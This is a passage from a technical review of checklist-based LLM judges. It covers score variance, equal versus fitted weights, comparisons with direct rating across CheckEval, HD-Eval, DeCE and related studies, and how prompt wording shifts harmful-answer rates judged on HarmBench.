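The second calculation concerns random error. With enough questions, mistakes average out if they are independent, but a judge that misreads one sentence can get six questions wrong at once.

Let v now be the variance of a single verdict, k the number of questions and r the correlation between any two verdicts on the same output. The variance of the sum is kv from the verdicts themselves plus k(k − 1)rv from the pairs that vary together. The mean is the sum divided by k, so we divide the variance by k²:

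variance of the mean = v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

A verdict that is yes nine times in ten has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With 20 such questions, the standard deviation of the score is 0.067 if the verdicts are independent. A modest correlation between verdicts (r = 0.2) more than doubles it, to 0.147.

Going from 20 to 100 questions at r = 0.2 only reduces the standard deviation from 0.147 to 0.137, and no number of questions gets it below 0.134. Twenty questions with this correlation give about as much precision as four independent ones, and even a thousand give less than five independent ones would. A 100-question checklist gives scores in steps of 0.01, but at this level of correlation a gap of 0.1 between two outputs would be weak evidence that one is better, because the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.2.

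A correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. The halo effect in *LLM Judges as Raters* was similar in size, but it concerned ratings, not yes/no verdicts. The right value for a particular checklist has to come from repeated runs or hand-checked verdicts. Repeated runs, though, won't reveal a misreading that the judge makes every time.

Five rewordings of "Is the notice clear?" are therefore a poor use of money in a long checklist, because the judge will mostly repeat its earlier mistake. A question about something new adds information even if it is the fifth on the list. Such repetition may be one reason CheckEval gained so little from its extra questions. Separate calls might also lower r.

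### Equal weights or fitted weights

If people have already scored some outputs, we can use regression to find the weights that best reproduce those scores from the verdicts. These weights often work no better than equal weights.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes looked at predictions from a few measurements, such as predicting how well applicants would do in graduate school. Formulas with equal weights predicted better than experts did, and on new cases they often did about as well as formulas with regression weights. According to Dawes, people are good at choosing what to measure and knowing whether higher or lower values are better, but bad at combining the measurements in their heads.

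Regression can lose its advantage because it also fits chance patterns in its sample. When there are few cases and the questions overlap, it can't reliably separate the contributions of two similar questions, and it may give one a large weight and the other almost none. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from the sample.

The choice of weights also affects ranking less than one might expect. Suppose many lift notices are judged on the four criteria, each criterion varies equally, and any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5 across the notices. They might be correlated because careful writers tend to get everything right. Scores with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1 then have a correlation of 0.96 with equally weighted scores. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two sets of scores is still 0.83.

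This argument suits checklists well, because a yes always means better and nobody has to estimate the direction. But the argument is about predictions over many cases. In the one notice that residents will read, the wrong day still does more harm than a missing apology. Making the correct day a required item deals with that problem more directly than a regression does.

Lee and colleagues used linear regression on 20% of SummEval to estimate a weight for each CheckEval question, and repeated this with five random samples. The weights lowered the average Spearman correlation with human ratings for 10 of 12 judges. Seven of the ten drops were no larger than the standard deviation across the five samples, and the average change over all 12 judges was −0.009. The largest changes were for two small models. The correlation fell from 0.434 to 0.375 for Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 0.419 to 0.456 for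 Gemma 2 9B.

So the weights did little harm, but fitting them required human scores and didn't reliably improve the results. Lee and colleagues kept the equal weights. They tried only a simple linear method, and they fitted it on 20% of SummEval, about 320 summaries, which is not many for lists of 23 to 35 overlapping questions. SummEval's consistency scores are also so lopsided that there is little to learn from them.

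### Where fitting helps

HD-Eval, by Liu, Yang and colleagues, has a more favourable result. GPT-4 splits a quality into criteria, then splits the most important ones again, down to three layers. The judge rates each criterion directly from 0 to 5 instead of answering yes or no, and a model trained on people's scores combines the ratings into a predicted score. To measure a criterion's importance, the method shuffles its scores and checks how much worse the predictions get.

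The table shows Spearman correlations with human scores for different ways of combining the criteria. The third dataset, SFHOT, contains short texts that systems generated from data about hotels. Except in the last row, training used half of each dataset and testing used the other half.

| Combining rule | SummEval | Topical-Chat | SFHOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.530 | 0.615 | 0.313 |
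| Linear regression | 0.534 | 0.617 | 0.443 |
| Decision tree | 0.430 | 0.549 | 0.274 |
| Random forest (many trees) | 0.504 | 0.626 | 0.397 |
| Small neural network | 0.535 | 0.638 | 0.432 |
| Linear regression, trained on a quarter of the data | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.390 |

On SummEval and Topical-Chat, linear regression performed almost the same as the plain average, as Dawes would have predicted. On the hotel texts, it performed much better. Perhaps some of the criteria GPT-4 generated had little to do with whether people found a hotel description natural, and the regression gave them little weight.

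The last row shows that regression can do badly with too little data. Fitted to 90 replies, a quarter of Topical-Chat, it did far worse than the plain average (0.519 against 0.615). The neural network did better, at 0.621.

Fitting can also help in a way that rank correlations don't measure. On SummEval, the neural network raised the Pearson correlation from 0.555 to 0.617, although the Spearman correlation barely changed. A fitted model can stretch or bend its scale to match the one people use, which makes the relationship between its scores and human scores closer to a straight line without changing the order much. This is useful if the scores need to mean the same as human scores, but not if only the ranking matters.

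Que and colleagues fitted weights for HelloBench too. Five annotators answered the checklists, on the same five levels as GPT-4o, and gave each text an overall score from 0 to 10. The researchers used linear regression on these answers and scores to fit weights for each kind of task, then applied the weights to GPT-4o's verdicts. On summaries, the fitted weights raised the Spearman correlation from 0.257 to 0.319. This is a clear gain for single texts, but the seven models ranked in the same order with or without the fitted weights, and that order agreed with people on 20 of 21 pairs.

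The weights are less reassuring. For answers to open questions, the checklist covers both whether the answer is factually correct and whether it seems human-written. Seeming human-written got the larger weight in all ten topics. For health questions, it got 13.6 out of 100, while factual correctness got 9.0. Few people would choose those weights for a health answer if asked directly. The annotators were university students, who may not have been able to spot every error, or there may have been too few errors to affect their scores. Either way, a fitted weight measures how well a verdict predicts people's overall scores rather than how much the criterion should matter.

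Some of these weights also rest on very little data. One task type, explanation, has only two instructions, so Que and colleagues had only eight texts, two from each of the four models, from which to estimate six weights. Many of the checklists also end with a question about whether the text is flawless. Answering it is nearly the same as rating the text directly, and it gets between 15% and 23% of the weight for open questions.

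The case for fitting weights is weak unless someone has at least a few hundred human scores for the same kind of text and can test the weights on texts the regression hasn't seen. Equal weights, or rough ones set by hand, are the better starting point.

### Floors and ceilings

A checklist can only separate outputs that get different verdicts on at least one question. Four equally weighted questions allow five scores, so many notices will tie. Weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1 allow eleven scores, which breaks some ties, but no weighting can separate two notices that both pass every question or both fail every question.

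Lee and colleagues found that CheckEval's groundedness checklist often gave uniformly low scores to poor replies in Topical-Chat, so the scores didn't separate bad replies from terrible ones. They expect more trouble with longer texts. If the first half of an essay is coherent and the second half isn't, the answer to "Is the essay coherent?" is no, just as it would be if the whole essay were incoherent. Giving partial credit or asking about each half separately would help.

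Among notices with scores at or near the maximum, the remaining differences may be mostly noise. A judge with s = 0.95 gives a perfect notice at least one undeserved no about 19% of the time, and that notice can easily score below one with a real fault that the judge overlooked. Harder questions can help separate the top notices, provided that they test for something readers want.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it multiplies the random error by the same factor as the differences between scores and leaves tied outputs tied. HelloBench subtracts 0.75, the score for an acceptable text, from each score and multiplies the result by 400. GPT-4o's average of 0.871 becomes 48.6, and GLM-4's 0.812 becomes 24.8. GLM-4 then looks half as good as GPT-4o, though the original scores differ by only 0.06.

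A pass mark can exaggerate differences in a similar way. In OpenBioRQ, three leading models had average scores between 0.39 and 0.53, but the share of questions they solved (those scoring at least 0.5) ranged from 29% to 60%. Jeong points out that the ranking of the models doesn't depend on the cut-off. The cut-off does affect the size of the gap, because one different verdict will move many answers close to 0.5 from unsolved to solved.

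### From single texts to a model's score

Comparing models requires averaging over many texts, which can be done in two ways. Suppose a model meets all four criteria for one instruction and 8 of 16 for another. Averaging the two scores gives the macro-average, (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Pooling all the verdicts gives 12/20 = 0.60, the micro-average, which InFoBench uses. The micro-average gives more weight to instructions with longer checklists, even if the only difference is how finely someone split them. The macro-average weights instructions equally, but each verdict on the 4-item list then counts four times as much as one on the 16-item list. The library by Zhou and Tan reports both.

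*MARCA* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses the macro-average. It has 52 questions that require web searches. For example, a request to report all the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes has a checklist of 14 items. Each model answers every question three times. For each run, Almeida and colleagues average the share of satisfied items over the questions, then report the mean and standard deviation of the three run averages. In English, with direct access to the search tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.885 ± 0.020 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.837 ± 0.062.

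The figure after the ± shows how much a model's results vary from run to run, and with three runs it is a rough estimate. It doesn't account for the choice of questions (a different model might do better on another 52) or for mistakes that the judge, GPT-4.1, makes in every run. If GPT-4.1 is consistently too generous about one kind of answer, the averages from all three runs will be too high by about the same amount, and the standard deviation can still be tiny.

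## How the results compare with direct rating

Lee and colleagues ran the largest comparison between a checklist and direct rating. They had 12 models, from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o, score the SummEval summaries and the Topical-Chat replies with CheckEval, the checklist method, and with two direct-rating methods, G-Eval and SEEval. The table gives each method's Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged across the 12 models.

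| Quality | G-Eval | SEEval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| **SummEval: average** | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Topical-Chat: coherence | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Topical-Chat: groundedness | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
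| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| **Topical-Chat: average** | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

CheckEval leads G-Eval by 0.08 on SummEval and 0.07 on Topical-Chat. Most of the lead comes from fluency, engagingness, naturalness and the coherence of summaries. The two methods are level on relevance and groundedness, though nine of the twelve judges did better with G-Eval on relevance. Weaknesses in the checklists could explain both results. Separate questions make it hard to weigh an article's points against one another, and the groundedness seeds never mention the facts that a reply should use.

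The gain also depends heavily on the judge. Mistral-Small, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o account for 63% of the total improvement over G-Eval on SummEval. Mistral-Small's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.45 and GPT-4o's from 0.32 to 0.50, while Mistral-Large, the best judge with either method, only went from 0.52 to 0.55. The median gain was 0.05. GPT-4o's 0.32 is odd because the older GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.51 with the same G-Eval prompt. So part of CheckEval's gain comes from improving the results of judges that handle the rating prompt badly. The choice of judge therefore matters less with CheckEval. On SummEval, the standard deviation of the correlations across judges was 0.04, compared with 0.10 for G-Eval.

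The paper appears to have two errors in its Topical-Chat figures. Its summary lists 0.43 as G-Eval's average Spearman correlation, but that is the average Pearson correlation. It also prints the same eight SEEval figures, to four decimal places, for Mistral-Small and Llama 3.1 8B, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake. Without those two judges, the averages are 0.51 for G-Eval, 0.54 for SEEval and 0.57 for CheckEval.

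On the QAGS news summaries, G-Eval's rating is itself a yes or no on whether the summary is consistent with the article, so this test compares one broad question with a list of narrower ones. The average Spearman correlation was 0.46 for the single question and 0.57 for the checklist, which did better for nine of the twelve judges.

### Was it a fair test of direct rating?

Lee and colleagues ran G-Eval once per output, at temperature 0, and used the rating it returned without the probability weighting that raised correlations by up to 0.085 in G-Eval's original tests. CheckEval's lead is only about 0.08. A list of 23 to 35 questions also produces fine-grained scores, whereas a single rating from 1 to 5 often produces ties. Some of CheckEval's advantage may therefore come from having more possible scores rather than from better judgements.

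To test whether more computation would help direct rating, Lee and colleagues had Mistral-Large rate each Topical-Chat reply three times with G-Eval and averaged the ratings. The Spearman correlation barely changed, from 0.6389 to 0.6387. But CheckEval's correlation with this judge was only slightly higher, at 0.6451, so the test is weak evidence about the judges that gained most from the checklist. G-Eval's designers also used far more ratings, 20 per reply, though in the SEEval comparison 20 ratings didn't help G-Eval with Claude 3 Sonnet either.

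CheckEval also gives the judge more detail about the task than G-Eval does. People divided each quality into parts and wrote the seed questions for CheckEval, so its fluency questions cover capitalization and sentence fragments. G-Eval's prompt has only a short definition and some evaluation steps. A fairer test would put the same questions into the direct-rating prompt as a rubric, which Lee and colleagues didn't try.

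In the broader comparison with published results, the gap between the strongest versions is small. CheckEval with Mistral-Large has average correlations of 0.55 on SummEval and 0.65 on Topical-Chat, while SEEval with Claude 3 Sonnet has 0.52 and 0.65. The judges differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison either, but it suggests that direct rating with a good prompt and a strong judge can come close to the correlations achieved with yes/no sub-questions.

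Another limit is that a judge's yes/no answers can't be expected to reproduce human ratings closely if people's own answers don't. Lee and colleagues had three people answer the checklists for 20 SummEval summaries. The people's checklist scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the original human ratings, and scores from three large judges had correlations of 0.72 to 0.73 with the people's checklist scores. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 summaries.

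On fluency, CheckEval did worse than G-Eval for summaries that people rated below 3, but much better for those rated 3 or higher, at 0.34 against 0.16. To explain the worse result, Lee and colleagues suspect that SummEval's annotators mostly judged whether a summary was easy to read, even though SummEval defines fluency by formatting, capitalization and grammar.

### Agreement between judges

Lee and colleagues emphasize agreement between judges more than agreement with humans. Their abstract reports an average improvement of 0.45 in inter-judge agreement. The gain in Krippendorff's alpha for all 12 judges is smaller, at 0.39 on both SummEval and Topical-Chat. On SummEval, alpha is 0.09 with G-Eval and 0.48 with CheckEval. The 0.45 matches the average gain in alpha over G-Eval across both datasets and six groups of judges (all judges, large, medium, small, GPT models, and the three with the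 best human agreement).

The alphas for G-Eval are hard to believe, though. To check whether the yes/no format explained the gain, Lee and colleagues converted G-Eval's ratings to two levels. For the three large judges on Topical-Chat, the converted ratings have a Fleiss's kappa of 0.57 but an alpha of 0.009. With two levels, many items and no missing ratings, the two statistics should be almost identical, because they differ only by a small-sample correction. Either one figure is wrong or the two calculations handled unreadable ratings differently.

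The results are more modest when measured by kappa. In this table, "converted" means that the top rating on Topical-Chat, or either of the top two on SummEval, counts as yes and any lower rating counts as no.

| Judges | SummEval: G-Eval | Converted | CheckEval | Topical-Chat: G-Eval | Converted | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Large | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
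| Medium | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Small | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| GPT models | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Best three | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Over the six groups and two collections, the average gain in kappa is 0.23, or 0.13 once G-Eval's ratings are converted to two levels. After conversion, a large gap remains for most groups on SummEval, but on Topical-Chat the gap disappears for the small judges and the best three. Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a large gap remains for every group.

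The meaning of the agreement figure also depends on whether it compares verdicts on single questions or final scores. Lee and colleagues don't say which, but single verdicts are much more likely. Fleiss's kappa would treat scores of 0.83 and 0.87 as a complete disagreement, so agreement on final scores based on two or three dozen questions could hardly reach 0.67. Their test of the yes/no format also makes sense only if they compared verdicts.

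High agreement on verdicts doesn't guarantee that judges agree about which texts are better. Suppose two judges answer two questions about 100 summaries, and both always say yes to the first question and no to the second. Kappa for the pooled verdicts is 1.0, but every summary scores 0.5, so neither judge has rated any summary above another. A checklist with some very easy questions and some very hard ones will raise kappa in the same way.

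The 12 judges agreed on relevance far more than on any other quality of the summaries, with a kappa of 0.76 overall and 0.88 among the large judges. But relevance was also the quality on which CheckEval matched people no better than G-Eval did. When three people answered the relevance checklist for 100 summaries, their kappa was only 0.53, and adding the three large judges lowered it to 0.49. So the judges apparently shared a reading of the questions that people did not fully share. The correlation between different judges' final scores would be a more useful figure.

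Jeong reports how well judges agreed on OpenBioRQ, a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions. The Spearman correlation between judges was 0.35 when they rated answers on a few abstract dimensions and 0.82 when they used a fixed checklist for each question. Jeong attributes the improvement to fixing the checklist before grading, so that every judge applies the same criteria.

That is probably right, but the checklist, unlike the abstract dimensions, also specified what a good answer contains, such as a particular protein or the fact that no trial has begun. Direct rating with the checklist in the prompt might have raised the correlation too. And since each question has its own checklist, judges can agree partly because some checklists are harder to satisfy than others.

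Better agreement between judges also doesn't show that their scores are right. Jeong has not yet compared the checklist scores with experts' judgements. In a separate task on the same benchmark, deciding whether a cited paper supports a claim, two judges from different model families agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.755. When a person without medical expertise did a preliminary check, their agreement with the two judges was lower, with kappas of only 0.29 and 0.51.

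### The largest reported gain

DeCE, a method for scoring legal answers, has the most impressive result against direct rating. Yu and colleagues compared several automatic scores with the judgements of four American legal experts. All the model-based methods used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and had access to the reference answer.

| Method | Pearson correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Direct rating from 0 to 4, with reasoning | 0.35 |
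| RAGChecker (splits both texts into claims) | 0.38 |
| G-Eval, rating precision and recall | 0.42 |
| GPTScore, rating precision and recall | 0.48 |
| DeCE | 0.78 |

The expert score favours DeCE, however. The experts judged precision and recall for 100 answers, and Yu and colleagues combined the two into an F2 score:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

F2 gives recall more weight than F1 does. An answer with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.75 gets an F2 of 0.73, compared with an F1 of 0.71. DeCE's own score has the same form as F2. The direct rating from 0 to 4 is an overall judgement, and its low correlation may partly reflect that difference. A lawyer who rated each answer as a whole might have ranked the answers differently from F2.

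Yu and colleagues chose F2, which weights recall more heavily than precision, partly because DeCE agreed with the experts better on recall (0.80) than on precision (0.69). Choosing the measure after seeing these results favors DeCE. Their sounder reason is that precision is unreliable when the reference answer doesn't list every valid authority.

Even so, RAGChecker's 0.38 is informative because RAGChecker also splits texts into claims and computes precision and recall with a formula, so it shares most of the features that distinguish DeCE from direct rating. The main difference is that DeCE builds its recall questions from the part of the reference answer that legal editors marked as required, while RAGChecker treats all claims alike. If that difference explains most of the gap, DeCE benefited more from the editors' knowledge of what matters than from splitting texts into claims.

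The separate scores reveal low precision that the direct rating missed. In direct rating, the judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the top mark on 71% of questions. Under DeCE, Gemini's median recall was about 1 but its median precision was only about 0.42, so the reference answer supported fewer than half of the points in a typical answer. Some of the unsupported points may be correct, but a lawyer would still want to check them.

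### Splitting the wrong text

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, kept more of the setting constant. In every condition, the judge got the same question, reference answer and candidate answer, and had to label the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. Only the instructions changed. They told the judge to do one of four things:

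- split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference;
- judge the candidate as a whole, using a short rubric that names correctness and completeness;
- split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each one;
- split both.

The questions came from three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose answers must cover several readings, QAMPARI has questions with long lists of answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Half the candidates were exact copies of the reference. The others were half-complete answers on ASQA and QAMPARI, and false ones on TruthfulQA. The table gives the percentage of correct labels and the average number of tokens per call on ASQA, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

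| Instruction | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA | Tokens (ASQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 63.1 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 517 |
| Judge as a whole | 75.6 | 99.4 | 95.6 | 442 |
| Split the reference | 92.5 | 99.6 | 97.1 | 568 |
| Split both | 81.9 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 764 |

On ASQA, the holistic prompt beat splitting the candidate answer by 7 to 16 points for every judge, including a fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the difference came from half-complete answers. GPT-4.1 classified only 16% of them as partial when it split the candidate answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference answer.

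The instruction should produce this result, because every claim in a half-complete ASQA answer is true, and a judge that checks only the candidate's claims will label the answer supported. A judge that did this perfectly would get all the full answers right and all the partial ones wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. On TruthfulQA, the errors are false statements in the candidate, which are easy to find by splitting the answer into claims, and the holistic prompt had no advantage.

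Which method does best also depends on what counts as a complete answer. Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand and accepted as complete nine ASQA answers whose constructed label was "partial". One gave the date the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified but not the date Congress passed it. With Zhang's labels, splitting the candidate was one or two answers ahead of the holistic prompt, and splitting the reference came last. The differences are tiny and one person chose the labels, but the results show how a strict test of coverage can penalize an answer that a reader would accept.

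Zhang's experiment doesn't test sub-question scoring, because no formula computes the label. The prompt also has the model write the label before the lists of claims, so the lists can't affect the label unless the model reasons first. The instruction to split into claims may direct the model's attention without making it check each one. A simple formula could compute the label from the lists: supported if the candidate covers all the reference claims, partially supported if it covers some, and unsupported if it covers none.

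### When the rubric is complicated

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared overall ratings with ratings of separate criteria. They used school essays on three tasks and responses from InFoBench, the instruction-following test. The essay criteria, such as organization or word choice, have graded scales, while the InFoBench criteria are yes/no questions, scored by the share answered yes. The table gives Kendall's τ with human scores when every prompt contained three graded examples and the judge rated each criterion in a separate call. For the essays, the figure for separate criteria is an average over all four or five.

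| Material | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, separate criteria | Llama 3.1 70B, overall | Llama 3.1 70B, separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay task 1 (complex rubric) | 0.387 | 0.535 | 0.571 | 0.520 |
| Essay task 4 | 0.687 | 0.675 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Essay task 6 | 0.644 | 0.620 | 0.680 | 0.625 |
| InFoBench | 0.585 | 0.471 | 0.578 | 0.426 |

Splitting the rubric into separate criteria helped GPT-4o a lot on the first essay task, whose overall rubric combines many sub-criteria and difficult decisions, but not on the other tasks. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting helps when the overall rubric is complex and adds unnecessary work when it isn't. But this rests on one judge's results on one task. Llama did worse with separate criteria on the same essays, and its overall ratings matched human ratings better than GPT-4o's separate ones did. Perhaps GPT-4o just had trouble with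 that overall rubric.

The columns also use different human scores. The judge's overall rating is compared with people's overall rating, and its organization rating with people's organization rating. If people agree less about one criterion than about the whole essay, the judge's correlation on that criterion will be lower even if it judges equally well. The InFoBench experts' overall ratings had a τ of only about 0.53 to 0.55 with their own shares of yeses, so overall ratings and shares of yeses measure somewhat different things even when people produce both.

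InFoBench also reports that agreement with human scores fell when the judge answered all the questions for a response in one call. Without examples, the τ between GPT-4o's proportion of yes answers and the human proportion was 0.464 with a separate call for each question, but 0.167 with a single call. For Llama, τ fell from 0.445 to 0.166. In the single calls, the judges leaned heavily towards yes. The drop was far larger than in the studies of CheckEval and RocketEval, or in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests with newer judges, so anyone who groups questions should first compare the results with those from separate calls on a sample.

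### Checklists as an aid to direct rating

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested whether and when a judge should use a checklist. Their judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The judges chose the better response in each of 885 pairs from LLMBar, a test with many deliberately misleading responses, and rated 250 InFoBench responses from 1 to 5.

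GPT-4o wrote the checklists with six different prompts:

- a baseline prompt for precise yes/no questions;
- a version that also takes the expected answer into account;
- versions with half and one and a half times as many questions;
- a version in which GPT-4o criticizes and rewrites its first list;
- the TICK prompt, without its examples.

For a request to differentiate 2x² + 5x, the baseline's sub-question is whether the response applies the power rule correctly. In the version with expected answers, the sub-question is whether the result is 4x + 5, which a weak judge can check without doing any calculus.

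Each judge evaluated each item ten times. Without a checklist, it wrote its reasons and then its choice or rating. With one, it first answered every question with yes, no or "not applicable". Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using checklists only where the ten evaluations without a checklist disagreed. For pairs, they measured disagreement by counting the votes for the less popular response, so a seven-to-three split would trigger the checklist at a threshold of three. For ratings, they used the standard deviation of the ten scores.

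Checklists helped judges choose between responses. Six of the eight judges were least accurate without a checklist. Selective use brought a significant gain in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist prompt: all six for both GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, five for Qwen2.5-7B, three for Qwen2.5-32B, and none for the other four judges. Furuhashi and colleagues tried five thresholds on the same pairs, so some of the gain may come from choosing a favourable threshold afterwards.

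For direct scoring, using checklists selectively produced no significant gain in any of the 48 combinations. Using checklists for more responses improved agreement with people for a few judges, such as Gemma 2 27B, and made little difference for others. No checklist prompt was best for every judge. The version with expected answers suited GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and the rewritten lists suited three other judges. With only 250 responses, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

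The human scores may also have been too noisy to reveal a small gain. The three experts' ratings of the InFoBench responses had correlations of only 0.35 on the easy tasks and 0.52 on the hard ones, whereas people agreed on more than 90% of the LLMBar pairs. A slight improvement in the ratings is much easier to detect on LLMBar.

A generated checklist can make scores less accurate when it adds requirements to the task. One InFoBench task is to identify the programming language of a short piece of code. The checklist has one question on whether the response recognizes the function "printf" as characteristic of C, and another on whether it recognizes the syntax as typical of C-like languages. A response that only names the language completes the task but fails both questions. People gave the response in this example a 5. Qwen2.5-7B also gave it a 5 without the checklist, but its score moved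 away from the human score when it used the checklist.

Furuhashi and colleagues tried to find the harmful questions by removing one at a time and having Qwen2.5-7B score the responses again. In the checklists that had moved scores away from human ratings, removing a question brought the score closer to the human rating about 40% of the time. They then read the questions with the largest harmful effects and judged more than 85% of them reasonable. Of those, 77% overlapped with criteria people had written for the same tasks. They conclude that human ratings may be inconsistent and need clearer criteria.

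Another possible explanation is that a reasonable question does harm when the judge answers it wrongly or gives it too much weight in the final rating. Some of the effects may also be random. Furuhashi and colleagues picked out checklists whose scores were unusually far from people's, and scores chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme when someone measures them again, whether or not a question is missing. Most of the effects on LLMBar were very small, which fits this explanation.

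In this experiment, the judge either writes free-form reasons or fills in a checklist before giving a direct rating. The checklist verdicts inform the rating but don't determine it, so the lack of a gain in direct scoring is weak evidence against computing the score from the verdicts.

### Why the results differ

The criteria may explain much of the advantage. CheckEval's judges had questions based on people's analysis of each quality, DeCE's had requirements from legal editors, and OpenBioRQ's had facts specific to each question. The direct-rating judges they were compared with had less of this information or had it in a less usable form. HelloBench provides a rough estimate of the effect. On summaries, adding the checklist to GPT-4o's direct-rating prompt raised its correlation with human judgments about two fifths as much as averaging its checklist answers did, though the figures may come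 from different texts.

What the questions cover matters more than how many there are. Zhang's judges wrote more when they split the candidate than when they judged it as a whole, yet they did worse on ASQA. On a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time when it split the candidate, whether or not it was told to consider "factual accuracy and completeness", compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic prompt. The judge needed a list of what the answer should contain, and splitting the reference provided one while using about 28% more tokens than the holistic prompt. Splitting both texts used over 70% more and was less accurate than splitting the reference alone.

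A larger token budget therefore doesn't explain those results, although it may explain part of CheckEval's lead. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 200 tokens for a set of checklist answers and 20 for a G-Eval rating. Direct rating could use the same number of tokens by letting the judge reason first or by averaging many ratings, and SEEval already uses some of the extra tokens for an explanation. Zhang limited output to 128, 256 and 512 tokens in separate runs, and the holistic prompt stayed ahead on ASQA at every limit.

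How much the formula contributes is still unknown. A study could measure this by having a judge answer a checklist and then give an overall rating, and comparing that rating with the share of yeses in the same answers. The judges in the study by Furuhashi and colleagues gave both checklist answers and an overall rating, so the comparison would need no new model calls. It would show whether the judge's rating is better than the share of yeses because the judge gives important faults more weight, or worse because the judge ignores faults it has just identified.

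## How the score changes with the wording of the prompt

Most comparisons of checklists with direct rating use one wording of each prompt, so part of any difference may come from the wording. A judge should give the same verdict to "Does the notice apologize?" and "Is there an apology in the notice?", and the opposite verdict to "Does the notice fail to apologize?" Judges sometimes change their verdict when a question is only reworded, or keep it when the question is negated.

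The two faults need separate tests, because a judge that answers no to everything is perfectly stable under rewording.

A prompt's general instructions, persona ("You are an experienced editor"), question wording and question order can all vary without changing the task. If a model writes a new checklist for every run, the meaning of the questions may change along with their wording.

### Twelve prompts for one safety benchmark

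Safety benchmarks often report the share of harmful requests to which a model gave an answer that a judge considered harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much that share depends on the judge's prompt. Six models each answered the 400 requests in the HarmBench benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the answers with 12 different prompts.

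Half of the prompts were atomic, meaning they told the judge to split the answer into claims and call the answer harmful if any claim gave usable dangerous information. The other half were holistic and asked for one overall judgement based on a rubric. Within each half, some prompts gave the judge an expert persona and others used neutral instructions. Zhang wrote each of the four combinations in three wordings, and all 12 prompts defined harm the same way. The table shows the percentage of answers judged harmful, averaged over the six models.

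| Prompt | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, expert | 6.6 | 5.7 | 15.8 | 9.3 |
| Atomic, neutral | 10.2 | 8.9 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Holistic, expert | 12.9 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Holistic, neutral | 14.5 | 9.2 | 17.6 | 13.7 |

Wording affected the results most. Prompts with the third wording gave an average harmful share of 17.0%, compared with 8.4% for the second. The difference was much smaller between atomic and holistic prompts (10.7% and 13.6%) and between expert and neutral ones (11.4% and 12.9%). For DeepSeek V3, the harmful share ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across all prompts, and from 13.3% to 33.3% across the three atomic prompts with an expert persona.

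This result depends heavily on the third wordings, though. Without them, the gap between atomic and holistic prompts is 3.8 points, larger than the 2.6-point gap between the first and second wordings. Zhang suggests that the third persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", made the judge stricter. But the neutral prompts have no persona, and their third wordings also gave the highest rates. The paper prints only the opening instructions, so the cause could also be in the message that followed.

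Most of the variation came from the 100 requests about copyright, where the share judged harmful varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. That could account for about 10 of the 12 points between the lowest and highest rates in the table, though this estimate is rough because the paper's category averages imply a lower overall rate than its main results do. Zhang's definition of harm, "specific, actionable information" that enables the harmful behaviour, fits instructions for a weapon much better than song lyrics. The prompt's wording may therefore matter most when the definition doesn't make clear whether a response is harmful.

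The models' ranking changed less between prompts than the rates did, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.89. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe with every prompt, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed.

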